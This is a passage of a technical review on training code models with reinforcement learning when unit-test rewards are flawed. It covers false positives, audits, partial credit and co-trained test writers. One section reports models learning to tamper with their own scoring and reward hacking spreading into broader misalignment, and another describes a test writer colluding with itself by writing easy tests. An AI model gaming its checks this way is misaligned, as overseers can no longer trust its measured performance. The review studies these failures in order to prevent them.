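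When correct and wrong programs both pass, GRPO doesn't favour the wrong ones. In 11.9% of the groups where any program passed, all the passing programs were wrong, so they received all the positive advantage. But their mistakes had little in common. For the largest source of false positives, all 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were different from one another. A bug specific to one problem is also unlikely to affect results on other problems.

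Neither experiment covers the most worrying fault in model-written suites, a wrong expected output that stays wrong throughout training. Plesner and colleagues drew new faults each time, and Zhang studied tests that accept too much. Gupta and Joshi describe a closer case in mathematics, where Zhu and Kang (2026) replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy across five benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. With several attempts per problem, the trained models solved fewer problems than the original models. A model-written test creates much the same situation when it is based on the same misreading of the problem as the solver's code.

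### What other training runs found

*Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi's review, separates errors that a model can learn to trigger from those it can't. Some of its examples come from Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments. When the checker accepted every answer containing one particular word, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%, because the model could add the word to any answer. When the trigger was a stock opening phrase instead, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

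How often the model uses the trigger at the start of training also matters, because GRPO can reinforce only what the model already produces. Training can collapse even when the error rate measured beforehand is tiny, if the trigger is easy to repeat and works on every problem.

Tolerance of random errors varies widely between models. In another experiment covered by Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark with the rewards for 40% of questions reversed, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although J was still 0.4. In a third set of experiments, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs lacked clipping, a standard limit on the size of each update. Restoring it recovered about 6 points in a short trial.

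False negatives in real checkers did less harm. A model trained on mathematics with a checker that sometimes rejected correct answers because of their format reached 51.8%, against 54.5% when the rejections were repaired. In a separate study, training with model judges that were at most 81% accurate made the model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. These two figures are the closest the review comes to a threshold, but they concern judges rather than unit tests and give little information about what happens between 81% and 92%.

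The evidence also comes mostly from Qwen models, which can improve without accurate rewards. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a version of Qwen. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its score on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse with random rewards. Researchers disagree about why Qwen improved, and one suggestion is that it had already seen the benchmark. A rising score during training therefore doesn't show that the tests are good. A control run with random rewards would show how much of the rise doesn't depend on the tests.

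### How much better tests add

Several teams have measured the benefit of better tests by keeping the problems the same and changing only the test suites. In one such comparison, He et al. trained Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 contest problems with the all-pass rule, using either TACO's existing tests or the harder ones from HARDTESTGEN. They evaluated the best checkpoint from the first 100 steps on 105 LiveCodeBench problems.

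| Qwen3-4B | Solved at first attempt | Solved within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Trained on TACO's tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| Trained on HARDTESTGEN's tests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

In slides for a 2026 conference, He and colleagues conclude that training on bad rewards is worse than not training at all. Their results support this only weakly. On 105 problems, the drop from 38.5% to 37.0% is less than two problems, and the table includes only one run with each set of tests. The gap between the two trained models within ten attempts is more convincing, at eight problems.

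They also fine-tuned the same model, without reinforcement learning, on one of its own answers to each of 4,989 problems. The resulting model solved 36.0% of problems at the first attempt when the answers had passed HARDTESTGEN's tests, 34.0% when they had failed, and 32.8% when they were chosen at random. Answers that passed the tests were therefore better training material, but all three resulting models scored below the original model's 38.5%.

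*Themis*, by Ye, Liu and colleagues, compares tests for four 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Their system has a model write programs that generate and validate inputs, then uses a known correct solution to compute the outputs. It keeps about 20 tests per problem, chosen for their ability to catch faulty programs. In the paper's evaluation, these tests caught 94.7% of the faulty programs, compared with 89.3% for TACO's tests. The next table shows average scores on LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+ and MBPP+.

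| Model | Before training | TACO's tests | Themis's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.1 | 52.7 | 53.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 52.9 | 55.3 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 42.6 | 54.9 | 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 57.2 | 57.9 | 59.4 |

The paper prints an average of 56.7 for the first model, but the model's benchmark scores in the paper average 53.9. With that correction, better tests added 0.8 to 1.8 points. Reinforcement learning with the existing tests had already added about 12 points for the two base models, which had no instruction training.

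The benefit was larger where the original suites were very weak. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct's score fell from 57.2 to 56.7 after training on 10,000 random problems from KodCode, the synthetic dataset. Rewards had quickly approached 1, so they differed too little between programs for the model to learn much. Removing problems that were too easy or had too few tests raised the score to 57.7, and replacing the tests for the remaining problems raised it to 58.8. Because the filter removed easy problems as well as those with too few tests, the first improvement can't be attributed to the tests alone.

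At larger scale, the advantage of one set of tests over another can disappear. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* trained Qwen3-32B on about 3,300 problems with several kinds of test, using about 40 tests per problem. The model reached 65.3% on LiveCodeBench with the paper's version of HARDTESTGEN's method and 65.8% with tests that a model wrote directly and that were then checked against a reference solution. The paper's own tests did better, at 67.8%.

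### Deciding which errors to repair

Like average recall, an average J can hide a few very bad suites. If 90 suites out of 100 have a J of 1 and the other ten have a J of −1, the average is 0.8. Dropping those ten removes a tenth of the problems and leaves only suites with a J of 1. If every suite has a J of 0.8, dropping some doesn't raise the average, and the options are to write better tests or accept slower learning. Problems whose suites have a J of zero or less should therefore be dropped first, even when the average is high.

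False positives are often just as concentrated. In Zhang's runs, repairing the 18 leakiest of 250 suites would have removed about half of the false positives. To find such suites before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with how much reward each problem later leaked. During training, false positives made up 45.9% of rewards on the problems this check flagged and 2.1% on the rest. The check can miss leaky suites on hard problems, because few of the model's programs pass the original tests.

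If the wrong programs that the tests accept share a trait the model could add to any answer, the tests should be fixed before training, even if only one program in a thousand has that trait at the start. A bug that gets past the tests on only one problem can usually wait.

In the experiments above, replacing an ordinary suite with a better one mostly raised first-attempt scores by one to three points, which gives a rough idea of how much the remaining errors matter. A team whose suites pass the audit on nearly every problem, and whose remaining errors are scattered and specific, has good reason to start training. A short trial comparing repaired and unrepaired suites can reveal a serious fault, but not a small one. Even with five runs of each kind, Zhang couldn't reliably detect a gap of less than 1.5 points.

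### Partial credit for imperfect suites

If some wrong tests will remain, the reward can be designed to limit their effect. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (August 2026) combines such a reward with stricter tests in a method called RobustTests.

A model first writes faulty programs. The method keeps those that pass some but not all of the existing tests, and only one for each pattern of passes and failures. The model then sees these programs and writes tests to catch them. A reference solution supplies the expected outputs. The method keeps a new test if a validator accepts its input and at least one faulty program fails it. It then groups tests that catch the same programs and picks some from each group, so that the suite covers many kinds of mistake.

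Even after this filtering, the researchers checked accepted tests by hand and found that about 10% were invalid. If the invalid tests were spread evenly, only about 1.5% of 40-test suites would have none, and the all-pass rule would reject correct programs on almost every problem. The model still learned well under that rule, so probably either the invalid tests were concentrated in a minority of problems or correct programs passed many of them anyway.

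Their reward gives a program that passes only some of the tests partial credit of up to 0.1. This is based on the assumption that a program that passes more tests is usually closer to being correct, which Li and colleagues' examples of brute-force programs give reason to doubt. Keeping this credit small limits the harm when the assumption is wrong. The table shows the researchers' results for Qwen3-32B on LiveCodeBench.

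| Tests | All-pass reward | With partial credit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tests (CodeContests+) | 65.41% | 66.30% | 0.89 |
| New tests without the input validator | 66.02% | 67.21% | 1.19 |
| New tests with the validator | 67.84% | 68.39% | 0.55 |

Partial credit helped most when the new tests were unfiltered and least when they were cleanest, as expected if it protects against wrong tests. The differences are small, though, and better tests added 2.43 points while the partial-credit reward added only 0.55. Changing its scale from 0.05 to 0.20 made little difference, but setting it to zero lowered the results. The method also needs a reference solution for every problem, so it can't be applied directly to problems that a model has invented.

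Another approach is to estimate the error rates and correct the training update for them. In one mathematics experiment in Gupta and Joshi's review, where the checker rejected correct answers in certain formats, a correction raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2%. It failed when the wrong reference answers matched the model's own mistakes, even though the researchers supplied the true error rates, because an overall rate doesn't identify which verdicts are wrong.

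### Learning only from failures

A few correct tests can prove that a program is wrong but never that it is right. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method based on this asymmetry. The method treats a failure as trustworthy and a pass as no evidence either way, so it lowers the probability of programs that fail but never directly raises the probability of programs that pass.

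Training a model to make its failing programs less likely can make worse programs more likely, and the method, NOPO, has two safeguards against this. It lowers a failing program's probability less strongly once the program has become much less likely than it was under the original model. It also multiplies the strength of this update by the share of programs in the group that passed, so a group with no passing programs has no effect.

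Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with 16 programs per problem and only the public tests, which contest sites show to everyone. These tests were correct but weak. Before training, 20.7% of the programs that passed them on CodeContests were wrong, as were 24.0% on LiveCodeBench. The next table compares NOPO with GRPO on the same tests.

| Benchmark and method | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 512 attempts |
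|---|---|---|---|
| *CodeContests* | | | |
| Before training | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
| GRPO | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| NOPO | 26.9% | 50.5% | 67.0% |
| *LiveCodeBench* | | | |
| Before training | 26.0% | 34.4% | 42.3% |
| GRPO | 29.4% | 36.2% | 41.7% |
| NOPO | 25.3% | 39.6% | 50.9% |

GRPO was clearly better for a user who wants one answer, despite the false positives in its reward. NOPO preserved more variety, so it solved more problems when allowed many attempts. This advantage carried over to other benchmarks. After training on CodeContests, NOPO solved 32.1% of unfamiliar Codeforces problems within 16 attempts, compared with 24.6% for GRPO. NOPO therefore suits a system that generates many programs and can later choose between them.

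NOPO's central assumption fails when a test is wrong. In the earlier group of eight programs, only three programs, all incorrect, passed the wrong test. NOPO would push down both correct programs and the other three incorrect ones, at three-eighths of full strength. If the test's expected output made all eight programs fail, NOPO would do nothing. A team should therefore use NOPO only after removing tests that reject correct programs, and only on problems where weak tests are the main remaining fault.

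### Reward hacking and its spread

Most of the false positives so far were programs with ordinary bugs that the tests missed. Zhang checked the accepted programs for signs of reward hacking, where a model learns to pass the tests without solving the task, and found none. The difference matters for training because an ordinary bug usually earns a reward on one problem, while a successful hack may work on hundreds, and each reward makes the model more likely to use it again.

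A model can't exploit a weakness it never discovers. In one experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, the training software allowed models to interfere with their own scoring, but only two of eight learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone. Models can also learn about hacking from earlier training. When six models first learned from another model's worked solutions, 1.2% of which contained hacking, two of them began to hack within 100 steps and their real performance collapsed. In a different experiment of this kind, a model eventually hacked in 99.9% of its attempts and solved 1.2% of its problems.

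Hacking succeeds most readily when honest rewards are scarce. This is another reason to remove tests that no correct program can pass, since a hack may be the only way to get any reward on a problem with such a test. Blocking access to the scoring also helps. In an evaluation of AI agents, hardening the grading software cut the rate of successful exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the share of tasks the agents completed.

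In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learns to hack its rewards can become more broadly misaligned, behaving badly in ways its training never rewarded. Switching to accurate rewards may only hide the problem. In a 2026 experiment by Beigi and colleagues, the rate of hacking fell to 3% under accurate rewards, but the model kept the ability to hack.

Zhang, who cites both results, notes that programs that pass weak tests by accident lack the cheating that seems to drive the broader change. Zhang did not test whether rewarding these programs also causes that change.

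## Rechecking the tests as the model improves

A check made before training judges the tests on programs from the starting model. In a best–worst check, the top and bottom solutions and all the mistakes in between come from that model. Training then favours wrong programs that pass the tests over wrong programs that fail them, and the model starts to write programs it never wrote before. These programs contain different errors, which the same tests now need to catch.

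### From 95% of errors to 20%

In the earlier group of eight programs, the weak suite's J fell from 0.5 to 0 as training removed the programs it rejected. A much stricter suite's J can fall in the same way. Suppose 20% of the starting model's programs for a problem are correct, and the suite accepts all of them and rejects 95% of the wrong ones. Wrong programs that pass then make up 4% of all programs. Training increases the shares of correct programs and accepted wrong programs by the same factor, until only 4% of programs fail the suite.

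| | Before training | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 20% | 80% |
| Wrong programs that pass | 4% | 16% |
| Wrong programs that fail | 76% | 4% |
| Share of wrong programs the suite rejects | 95% | 20% |
| Share of passing programs that are correct | 83% | 83% |

The suite's J falls from 0.95 to 0.20, although nobody has changed a test and the model has learned no new mistakes. A passing program is as likely to be correct as before, but the model has little left to learn from these tests. If the model also finds new wrong programs that pass, the value in the last row falls too.

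Lee, Hwang and Lee (2025) measured this decline most clearly, in *Learning to Generate Unit test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B to write tests and another to write programs. The valid tests in a suite caught 62.6% of the coder's programs on average at first, but only 37.5% after the coder trained against those tests. Some of the programs that weren't caught were correct, but the trained coder solved only 15.3% of the benchmark's problems, so correct programs can explain only part of the drop.

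A check can also remain accurate as the model trains. In Zhang's runs with MBPP's original tests, the audit made before training predicted which problems would leak reward about as well late in training as early on, with rank correlations of 0.76 and 0.77. The small models in those runs mostly kept making the mistakes they had started with.

### What to watch during training

The most direct signal is the gap between the pass rate on the training tests and the pass rate on reserved tests, which are tests for the same problems that never count towards the reward. In the example, perfect reserved tests would show this gap growing from 4 to 16 percentage points. That growth means the model is getting more reward for wrong programs. It doesn't mean the model is getting better at exploiting flaws in the tests, because the share of passing programs that are wrong stays at 17%. If that share rises,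 wrong programs that pass are increasing at a faster rate than correct ones, which is a reason to look for reward hacking.

This comparison uses programs already sampled in the training run, so it needs extra executions but no extra sampling. Zhang found false positives this way on 74 problems where the earlier audit had found none. The audit missed them mainly because its sample was small. It had a median of 14 passing programs for each of these problems, and a mistake that occurs in 5% of passing programs has a 49% chance of not appearing among 14.

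Reserved tests written by the same model can share the training tests' mistakes, in which case the pass rates rise together and the gap stays small. Reserved tests can also have mistakes of their own, which widen the gap even when the training tests are sound.

Many teams instead compare the training reward with scores on other problems. This is useful, but a gap between the two can have causes unrelated to the tests. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to fix software and retired any task once all eight attempts at it passed. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified peaked at 64.2% and fell by 8.6 points over the next 200 steps, while the training reward, which counted retired tasks as solved, fell by only 3.4%. The model was forgetting what it had learned: when the researchers retested it on the retired tasks, its average reward had dropped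 from about 0.95 at step 350 to 0.85 at step 500. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on the same tasks stayed at about 0.97.

A second measure to track is the share of groups in which every program passes. A rising share means either that the model has mastered the problems or that the tests are too weak to find its remaining errors. In the example, if programs pass independently, all eight in a group pass 72% of the time, compared with 17% under an accurate suite.

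Liu and colleagues show that apparent mastery can be misleading. They began with 17,861 tasks whose tests failed on the original code and passed on the developers' fix. For 5,351 of these, a plausible but wrong patch also got full reward. They strengthened the tests for most of those tasks, then trained one model on the original tests and another on the stronger tests for the same 4,889 tasks. By step 250, the model trained on the original tests had mastered 40.9% of the tasks, and the other model 29.0%. Yet the model trained on the stronger tests scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified at step 200, while the other scored no more than 55.5% at any point up to step 350. Most comparisons in the paper rest on a single run, but the result suggests that much of the extra mastery was false.

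Programs from a sample of the all-pass groups should therefore also be run on the reserved tests. This matters most when the training software drops mastered problems, because nobody will see programs written for them again.

The third signal is the best–worst check, repeated on fresh samples from the current model. If more suites fail it than before training, the tests probably disagree about the new programs. The ranking can also become less reliable. *ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used several fixed rules to choose solutions and tracked how often those solutions failed the official tests. One rule chose the solutions that passed the most tests, as the best–worst check does. The failure rate fluctuated during training and sometimes rose.

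The repeated check would not detect the decline in the example. Once 96% of programs pass every test, a sample of 16 has a 52% chance of containing no failures, so the programs can't be ranked. If a program fails, it ranks last and all the others tie for first, including the wrong programs that the tests accept. The top program then passes every held-out test, so the check can only pass or tie. A rise in ties therefore deserves as much attention as a rise in failures.

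These studies don't establish how often to recheck. In the example, the suite gets worse as the pass rate rises, so it is better to recheck after a large rise in the pass rate than after a fixed number of steps. The strongest recheck is to repeat the audit on labelled problems, using the current model's programs. Of 50 passing programs from the later stage of the example, about eight would be wrong.

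### Training the test writer alongside the coder

When a recheck shows that the tests have become too weak, they need to be replaced with better ones. Several methods automate this by training a test-writing model alongside the coder, so that the tests adapt to the coder's current mistakes.

In Wang and colleagues' method, CURE, one model writes 16 programs and 16 tests for each problem. Each program's reward is the number of trusted tests it passes, and a program counts as correct if it passes all of them. If every correct program passes a generated test, the test's reward is the number of wrong programs it rejects. If any correct program fails the test, the test's reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass it. In the earlier example with six programs, T4 would get 3, T2 and T3 would get 2, T1 and T6 would get 1, and the wrong test, T5, would get −2.

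The reward comes from an estimate of a quantity called μ:

μ = p<sub>u</sub>(1 − p<sub>01</sub>) − (1 − p<sub>u</sub>)p<sub>00</sub>

Here p<sub>u</sub> is the share of generated tests that are correct, p<sub>01</sub> is the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and p<sub>00</sub> is the chance that a wrong program passes an incorrect test. If, as the paper assumes, correct programs pass all correct tests and fail all incorrect ones, μ equals the tests' average discriminative power.

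CURE raised test accuracy by 37.8 percentage points and the share of problems solved at the first attempt by 5.3 points, averaged over models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. For the 14-billion-parameter model, test accuracy on Codeforces problems rose from 20.7% to 82.3%. A simpler reward, which gave 1 to any test that all the correct programs passed, produced more permissive tests. Wrong programs passed 42.2% of the correct tests, compared with 36.5% under CURE's reward.

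UTRL, a method from Lee and colleagues, alternates between training the test writer and training the coder. It needs a reference solution for each problem, and a test counts as valid if that solution passes it. The test writer's reward has two parts: the share of the coder's programs that fail at least one valid test, and the share of its own tests that are valid. Suites below a minimum length are penalized, because a single trivial test could otherwise score perfectly on the second part. The coder's reward is the fraction of valid tests it passes.

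The coder trained this way solved 15.3% of TACO's evaluation problems, almost as many as one trained on the dataset's own tests (15.9%). A coder trained on tests from GPT-4o solved less than 12%. The test writer only partly kept pace with the improved coder. The share of programs its tests caught rose from 37.5% to 44.7% in the second round but did not improve notably in a third.

*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (September 2026) also uses a reference solution, but changes the reward partway through training. In the first stage, a test earns 1 if it agrees with the reference solution and isn't copied from the problem's examples. The second stage begins once about 75% of tests succeed. The model then sees one of its own wrong programs, and its test earns 1 only if the reference solution passes and that program fails. These programs come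 from a buffer that covers only recent training steps, so old mistakes drop out. Starting with the second reward didn't work, because the model almost never earned it.

Training a 7-billion-parameter model with this method raised the share of problems it solved at the first attempt from 14.4% to 24.1% on TACO and from 28.6% to 37.0% on LiveCodeBench. When it used its own tests to choose among 16 programs, it solved 35.4% of TACO problems, up from 18.7% before training. The programs' reward during training came only from the dataset's tests, so the experiment doesn't show that the generated tests would work as a reward.

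*Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (Nunez and Najafirad, 2026), published the same month, rewards each generated test for how much its results reveal about the programs' quality. The method scores each program by the fraction of trusted tests it passes. A generated test's reward is the mutual information between its results and these scores, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If four programs pass all the trusted tests and four pass half of them, a test that only the better four pass gives one bit of information, and a test that all eight pass gives none. A test that only the worse four pass would also give one bit, so the method sets the reward to zero unless better programs tend to pass it.

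The fractional scores matter early in training, when almost no program passes every trusted test. If programs were labeled only as right or wrong, nearly all would get the same label, and no test could provide information about that label. The method, called CoVer, also samples 32 tests per problem and keeps 16, preferring tests with distinct inputs and distinct patterns of passes and failures.

CoVer raised the average score on five benchmarks from 30.2% to 35.9% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 35.8% to 42.9% for a 14-billion-parameter one. The smaller model reached 33.5% when trained only to write programs, with the same trusted tests, so more than half of its gain under CoVer didn't depend on learning to write tests. CoVer also scored 0.8–1.4 points higher than CURE, but the CURE scores match those in CURE's own paper, which used different numbers of problems for two of the benchmarks.

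| Method | Source of truth | What a good test does | What the coder's reward uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | Trusted tests | Accepts correct programs and rejects wrong ones | Trusted tests |
| UTRL | Reference solution | Adds to a valid suite that catches the coder's programs | Generated tests that the reference solution passes |
| Two-stage method | Reference solution and trusted tests | Agrees with the reference solution, then exposes a recent mistake | Trusted tests |
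| CoVer | Trusted tests | Separates better programs from worse ones | Trusted tests |

All four therefore need trusted tests or a reference solution for every training problem, and only UTRL trains its coder on the generated tests.

Tests updated to target the coder's current mistakes can also stop covering its old ones. *Code-A1* keeps a "Mistake Book" of tests that earlier programs failed and includes them in the reward. But it deletes a test once the coder passes it, so a bug that returns may go unnoticed until a new test catches it. Keeping a sample of the deleted tests would guard against the kind of forgetting that Liu and colleagues observed.

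### Training without trusted tests

Without an outside source of truth, the test writer can earn its reward in ways that make the tests worse. If it is rewarded for tests that programs pass, trivial tests earn the most. *Code-A1* describes a form of this called self-collusion, in which a single model sees its own program and writes easy tests for it. To prevent this, *Code-A1* trains two separate models with opposing rewards. But a test writer rewarded only for making programs fail could write tests with impossible expected outputs, so *Code-A1* still runs every test on a reference solution and corrects any wrong output.

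If the programs' majority output replaced the trusted tests, a shared misreading of the problem would distort both rewards. In the earlier case, four of six programs count duplicates separately. If the method treats those four as correct, CURE's formula assigns a reward of 2 to T5, the wrong test, and −2 to T2, the correct one. The model would learn to write more tests like T5, and the one correct program would get no reward. Meanwhile, agreement between programs and tests would rise. Nunez and Najafirad give such coordinated errors as one reason a version of CoVer without trusted tests remains future work.

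Fan and colleagues tried several kinds of training without trusted tests. In one, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote a fixed set of tests before training and then trained on them with the all-pass rule. Its average score on programming problems fell from 34.7% to 31.1%. The whole net drop came from two sets of 60 problems, on which the model solved 13 fewer than before training, so the size of the loss is uncertain. When the model wrote new tests throughout training but wasn't trained to write better ones, its average score was 32.9%.

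The paper's own method, ZeroCoder, did better. It uses the pass matrix to choose the solutions most likely to be correct and rewards those. It then rewards tests that agree with a chosen solution and catch deliberately damaged copies of it. Without labels, the same model reached 35.1% to 39.8%, depending on the rule for choosing solutions. Training without trusted tests can therefore work, at least on the existing contest and exercise problems in this experiment.

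The tests themselves improved less evenly. With the rule that gave 39.8%, the average LiveCodeBench test went from catching 6.2% of damaged programs to catching 20.1%, but the share of tests with correct outputs fell from 84.4% to 75.2%. Under an all-pass reward, the increase in wrong tests could outweigh the benefit of catching more damaged programs.

Another version of ZeroCoder used ten problems with trusted labels to adjust its selection rule. Before each training step, it tried 80 settings of the rule on these problems and kept the one that most often chose a correct solution. This took 2% of the time for each step and raised the model's score further, to 42.2%. The ten problems also supplied accurate rewards during training, but versions that used the same problems with a fixed rule did worse, so at least some of the gain came from readjusting the rule before each step.
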